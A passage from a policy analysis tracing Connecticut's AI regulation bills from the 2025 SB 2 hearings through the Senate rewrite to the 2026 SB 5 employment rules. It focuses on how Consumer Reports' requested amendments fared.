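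Chamber of Progress estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut, or roughly $60 per resident. The committee's summary omits the assumptions behind that total, such as how many companies would have to comply or whether the cost would recur, so the estimate is a reason for caution but not a reliable forecast. Consumer Reports called the duties "basic due diligence" and offered no estimate, although the broader definitions and longer notices it wanted would have added to the cost. Matthew Wallace, who runs the small Connecticut company VRSim, supported the bill and said that limiting tests to bias kept the extra cost low.

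Chamber of Progress also argued that nobody can determine whether a person or a tool caused a discriminatory outcome. Consumer Reports had made almost the same point about the phrase "alters the outcome", but it concluded that the law should cover any output capable of changing a decision. That conclusion is better if the aim is to inform people. The difficulty of determining the cause is a stronger objection to a ban, because an enforcer would have to prove that the product was at fault.

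The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* had called the previous year's bill a "groundbreaking step". In 2025 the Forum, a think tank on data policy, told the committee that the new version was "significantly more expansive" and would cover more kinds of technology than existing state laws. This conflicts less with Consumer Reports' view than it seems to, because the bill had added duties for general-purpose AI models, which Consumer Reports did not discuss, while the bill's test for a "substantial factor" was narrower than Colorado's. Both groups recommended borrowing from Colorado, but the Forum also wanted to borrow from Virginia's bill, which Consumer Reports opposed.

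### How conditional was the support?

Groups with similar complaints described their positions differently.

| Group | Stated position | Among its requests |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Support | Ban discrimination; allow appeals against any unfair decision |
| Consumer Reports | Support if amended | Ban discrimination; end the right to cure |
| ACLU of Connecticut | Support if amended | Require companies to fix discrimination they find |
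| Center for Democracy & Technology | Support if amended | Give more detailed notices; narrow the exemptions |
| NAACP Connecticut | Oppose unless amended | Close loopholes and exemptions |

All five signed a joint statement with four other groups, including the state's AFL-CIO labour federation. In the statement, published by the ACLU of Connecticut, the groups made some requests that Consumer Reports did not make in its own testimony. They wanted companies to test whether their systems were valid, which might have exposed the faulty sepsis predictor, and they wanted the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities to help enforce the law. They also asked lawmakers to keep the right to appeal to a human, but did not mention how few decisions people could appeal.

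The groups' positions were labeled fairly loosely. The ACLU of Connecticut (2025) said in a press release that the groups could not support the bill without changes, a day after EPIC had written "in support". The committee's summary listed Consumer Reports under general comments, as a think tank "requesting amendments", but listed the Center for Democracy & Technology as supporting the bill if amended. The summary mentioned that Consumer Reports planned to support an amended bill but omitted the group's request for a ban on discrimination, one of its most important demands.

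Two weeks earlier, Consumer Reports (2025) had taken a harder line on Virginia's House Bill 2094, opposing it unless lawmakers amended it. It attacked that bill's duty of care in almost identical words, so the duty of care alone does not explain the difference. Virginia's definitions were narrower, covering only systems "specifically intended" to make or substantially influence decisions, and companies could avoid the bill's requirements by saying that AI was not the "principal basis". Consumer Reports did not request a private right of action in its Virginia letter, which suggests that the right to sue did not decide its position.

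Maryland's Senate Bill 936 had similarly narrow definitions, yet Consumer Reports (2025) supported it with amendments on the same day as the Connecticut hearing. The sponsor, Senator Hester, had brought amendments that widened the definitions and removed the duty of care. Consumer Reports therefore seems to have given a sponsor's willingness to change a bill as much weight as the bill's original text.

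Consumer Reports promised to support the bill if lawmakers accepted "a number of" its amendments, without saying how many or which ones. That left room to bargain, but Maroney could not tell from the testimony what would be enough.

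## What happened to the bill and to Consumer Reports' requests after the 2025 hearing?

The General Law Committee approved a substitute for the 2025 bill in March, within weeks of the hearing, and kept nearly everything Consumer Reports had objected to. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, companies still owed only a duty of care, those that completed the listed tasks still got the rebuttable presumption, and the attorney general was still the only enforcer.

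The committee's substitute bill closed one loophole. The exemptions for performing a "narrow procedural task" and for detecting decision-making patterns no longer covered software that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Only software that made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one counted as high-risk, so the two exemptions no longer exempted any high-risk software.

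That made the definition of "substantial factor" even more important, but the committee did not fix its weaknesses. An AI output still had to alter the outcome of a decision to count, and a company could still avoid the rules if a person had "meaningfully considered" the data.

The substitute also contained a full defense, similar to the one in the 2024 bill, that Consumer Reports had not mentioned in its testimony. To use it, a company had to discover the violation through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and show the attorney general that it had mitigated any harm. The mitigation requirement made the defense more demanding than the right to cure, since an employer that had unlawfully rejected women, for example, would have had to do something for them as well as repair the software.

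### The Senate's rewrite

On May 14 the Senate replaced the bill's entire text. Craven (2025) reports in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* that leading Democrats spent the day working out a compromise with Republicans. Maroney had filed another rewrite that still defined algorithmic discrimination, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's copy. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists that rewrite as never called.

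Republicans including John Kissel and Paul Cicarella backed the version that senators adopted, and their names appear on the Connecticut General Assembly's copy of the amendment. Both had spoken against the bill in the Judiciary Committee. The bill then passed 32 to 4, compared with 24 to 12 the year before.

The Senate's rewrite removed the duty of care, and with it the presumption, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the annual reviews for discrimination. It also dropped the requirement that developers document their high-risk systems for customers. Consumer Reports had asked for a ban on algorithmic discrimination, but the Senate deleted the weaker duty already in the bill. The bill had never contained a ban, although Craven describes the Senate as removing one. Ordinary discrimination law still applied.

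The Senate kept most of the individual rights. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the new text lists notice before a decision, an explanation after a rejection, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal if the decision relied on wrong data. It no longer mentions the March version's right to examine the data, without which errors are harder to correct.

The Senate also adopted Consumer Reports' proposed definition of "substantial factor" almost word for word. To qualify, an AI output had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" it. The Senate removed the exclusion for human involvement.

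This definition would have covered Dana, the imaginary applicant whose résumé the software scored at 38. The notice and the explanation might have led her to suspect discrimination and see a lawyer. But nobody would have had to check how many women the software rejected, so the figures she needed might not have existed.

Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator from New Haven, made a similar complaint. He voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it" because he thought it would do little to protect minorities. Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, still thought the bill was needed because the Trump administration had discarded federal AI rules written under President Biden. There was a reasonable case for passing the disclosure rules on their own, since secrecy was the main reason people struggled to use existing law.

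The rewrite also covered fewer decisions, dropping insurance and health care apart from public programs such as Medicaid. Two of the four faulty systems in Gedye's testimony were hospital tools, and the rewrite would not have covered either one.

In February, Consumer Reports had objected to an exemption for companies covered by HIPAA, though it relieved them of very little. The objection became accurate once the Senate exempted health care providers and health plans from the disclosure rules entirely, apparently even when they were hiring staff.

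CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) describes HIPAA as the only exemption left and says every other business must disclose its use of AI to consumers who interact with it. The official analysis also lists an exemption for anyone carrying out a federal contract. But CBIA had a point about small employers and landlords, many of which would have been exempt under the version the Senate passed in 2024.

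### Why the House did not vote

The rewrite did not win over Lamont. Before the Senate debate, he told reporters that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". He also thought the state already had strong consumer protection laws. Ritter, the House speaker, said he would love to call the bill for a vote if the senators had reached a deal with the administration.

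The last action listed for the bill on the tracking site BillTrack50 is its placement on the House calendar on May 16. CT Mirror reports that House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call a vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, as in 2024. Vin Candelora, the House Republican leader, thought that Congress should regulate AI and that a single state could not.

Lamont's "stricter and broader" complaint fit the March substitute much better than the Senate's version, which required far less of companies than Colorado's 2024 law. His objection to a patchwork of state laws applied to almost any state law on AI, so Maroney could not have answered it by weakening the bill.

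Consumer Reports does not appear to have published a statement on the rewritten bill or its failure. Its view of the rewritten bill is also unclear from its February testimony, because the group had promised support if lawmakers accepted "a number of" its amendments, and the Senate accepted a few of them but deleted the duties that others were meant to strengthen.

### What passed by other routes

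Some of SB 2's less disputed parts became law in 2025 anyway. According to CT Mirror, the state budget included $500,000 for the online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs. Legislators also made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, effective October 1, 2025.

A separate privacy law, Senate Bill 1295, came closer to what Consumer Reports wanted. CT Mirror says the law lets people opt out of the automated use of their personal data for significant decisions about housing, insurance, health care, education, criminal justice and employment. They can also question such a decision and, if it concerns housing, correct inaccurate information and have the decision reevaluated. Rejected tenants therefore gained some of the protections SB 2 had offered.

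Another bill, Senate Bill 1484, would have addressed algorithmic discrimination against employees and required employers to disclose AI's role in assessing them. It passed the Judiciary Committee but went no further.

### The 2026 law

The next year, legislators put their AI rules into Senate Bill 5 (SB 5). The official bill history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate passed it on April 21 and the House on May 1. Lamont signed it on May 27, and it became Public Act 26-15. Its formal title is the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's bulletin *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*.

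*SB 5 in Five*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes the law as a set of targeted rules rather than a single framework for high-risk AI. Its 39 sections cover companion chatbots, social media for minors, whistleblowers at AI companies and hidden labels in AI-made media, among other topics. The sections that most resemble SB 2 cover only employment, including hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and don't apply to landlords choosing tenants or banks choosing borrowers.

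From October 1, 2027, an employer must give applicants and employees written notice before it uses software as a substantial factor in one of these decisions. The text that the Connecticut General Assembly adopted requires the notice to include the software's trade name, its purpose, the categories and sources of personal data it will use, and "how the personal data will be assessed". Employers can withhold trade secrets on the same terms as in the 2025 bill.

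OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office, seems to require these contents in the notice only when the decision is "not adverse". The adopted text has no such limit, and the notice has to come before the decision in any case.

This notice is better than the one in the Senate's 2025 version. If the employer took the duty seriously, Dana might learn that the software assessed her work history for gaps, and could explain her career gap to the recruiter. After a rejection, though, the law gives her no right to an explanation, to correct her data or to appeal.

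An earlier draft of SB 5, approved on March 16, let people examine and correct wrong data from third parties, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's committee report. At the March 4 hearing, the American Staffing Association had said that giving notice after a decision was unfeasible. The state AFL-CIO wanted human review of all AI decisions, and impact assessments before employers used the software. The final text contains none of these measures.

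The definition of "substantial factor" also became narrower. The adopted text requires an output that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of the decision. FPF correctly calls this narrower than Colorado's 2024 test, though the law firm Holland & Knight likened the definition to Colorado's. The wording is close to what Consumer Reports had criticized in 2025, and arguably worse, because the attorney general must also prove that the output altered the outcome "meaningfully". The law also exempts software whose use is "incidental" to the decision, without defining the word. An employer could call Dana's score incidental as easily as it could have called résumé scoring a narrow procedural task.

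An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants must still give the notice if the ranking meets this test. But the chatbot's developer has to supply information for the notice only if someone marketed, sold, configured or licensed the product to influence employment decisions. The employer may therefore have to explain, without the developer's help, how the chatbot assesses data.

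The law's treatment of discrimination is closer to what Consumer Reports wanted. It amends the existing ban on employment discrimination so that an employer can't use the software as a defense, and it includes no duty of care or presumption. This part took effect on October 1, 2026. A court or the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

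According to the committee report, such testing was a defense in the March version, so the final text is tougher on employers here. The final text also dropped a "safe harbor" program that the service workers' union SEIU 32BJ had criticized. None of Consumer Reports' three objections to a separate duty of care applies to this arrangement. But the law does not add the ban on selling discriminatory products that Consumer Reports had also requested. An older clause forbids anyone to aid a discriminatory employment practice, and the new law leaves open whether a software vendor could be liable under that clause.

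FPF notes that the law does not require bias audits or risk assessments. Good test results may help an employer in court, but bad ones may help the other side, so employers have reasons both to test and to avoid testing. By 2026 Colorado had revised its own law, and FPF describes the new version as similarly focused on disclosure.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. For violations up to December 31, 2027, the office may give an employer 60 days to fix the problem. Since the notices don't start until October 2027, this option covers only their first three months.

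O'Keefe, who had said the 2025 bill came too early, supported several parts of SB 5 at the hearing. The committee's summary records no objection from him to the employment rules, but business groups opposed them. CBIA called the rules unnecessary, as did the Connecticut Bankers Association, which cited Tong's memo on how existing discrimination law applies to AI.

### How each request fared

The table follows the requests in Consumer Reports' *SB 2* (2025), the February testimony. The last column covers only SB 5's employment rules.

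| Request | March 2025 substitute | May 2025 Senate version | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the "narrow procedural task" and "decision-making patterns" exemptions | Kept, but without effect if AI is a substantial factor | Same as March | Gone, but "incidental" uses are exempt |
| Use Colorado's 2024 test for "substantial factor" | No | Yes, almost word for word | No: "meaningfully alters the outcome" |
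| Ban discrimination instead of imposing a duty of care | No | No ban, and no duty of care | No new ban, but AI is no defense under the existing one |
| Failing that, drop the presumption | No | Gone, along with the duty | None |
| Put the traits measured, the method, their relevance and any human role in the notice | No | No, and the description of the system is gone | Partly: data categories and how they are assessed |
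| Cut or limit the "best interest" exception to appeals | No | No | No right to appeal |
| Apply the law to insurers | No | Special treatment gone, but insurance decisions not covered | Covered as employers only |
| End the HIPAA exemption | No | Wider exemption | No exemption, but health care decisions not covered |
| End the exemption for AI acquired by federal agencies | No | Replaced by one for people carrying out federal contracts | No such exemption |
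| Remove the right to cure | No: guaranteed for a year, then optional | Yes: none listed | Optional, for violations through 2027 |
| Add a private right of action | No | No | No |

### Did Consumer Reports take a position on SB 5?

Consumer Reports does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill heard in March 2026. The committee's report on that hearing summarizes testimony from dozens of people and groups, but none from Consumer Reports. The organization may have talked to legislators privately, as it had with Maroney before the 2025 hearing.

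Other groups made some of the same demands. SEIU 32BJ, the AFL-CIO, AFT Connecticut and Connecticut Voices for Children, a research and advocacy group, all asked for a private right of action. The AFL-CIO also wanted to close what it called a "trade secret" loophole.

Consumer Reports also commented on two other Connecticut laws in 2026. It said that it "strongly supports" the signing of SB 4, a privacy law. It praised HB 5563, which restricts prices based on personal data, for improving on Maryland's law, but complained of loopholes that arguably exempt secret discounts.
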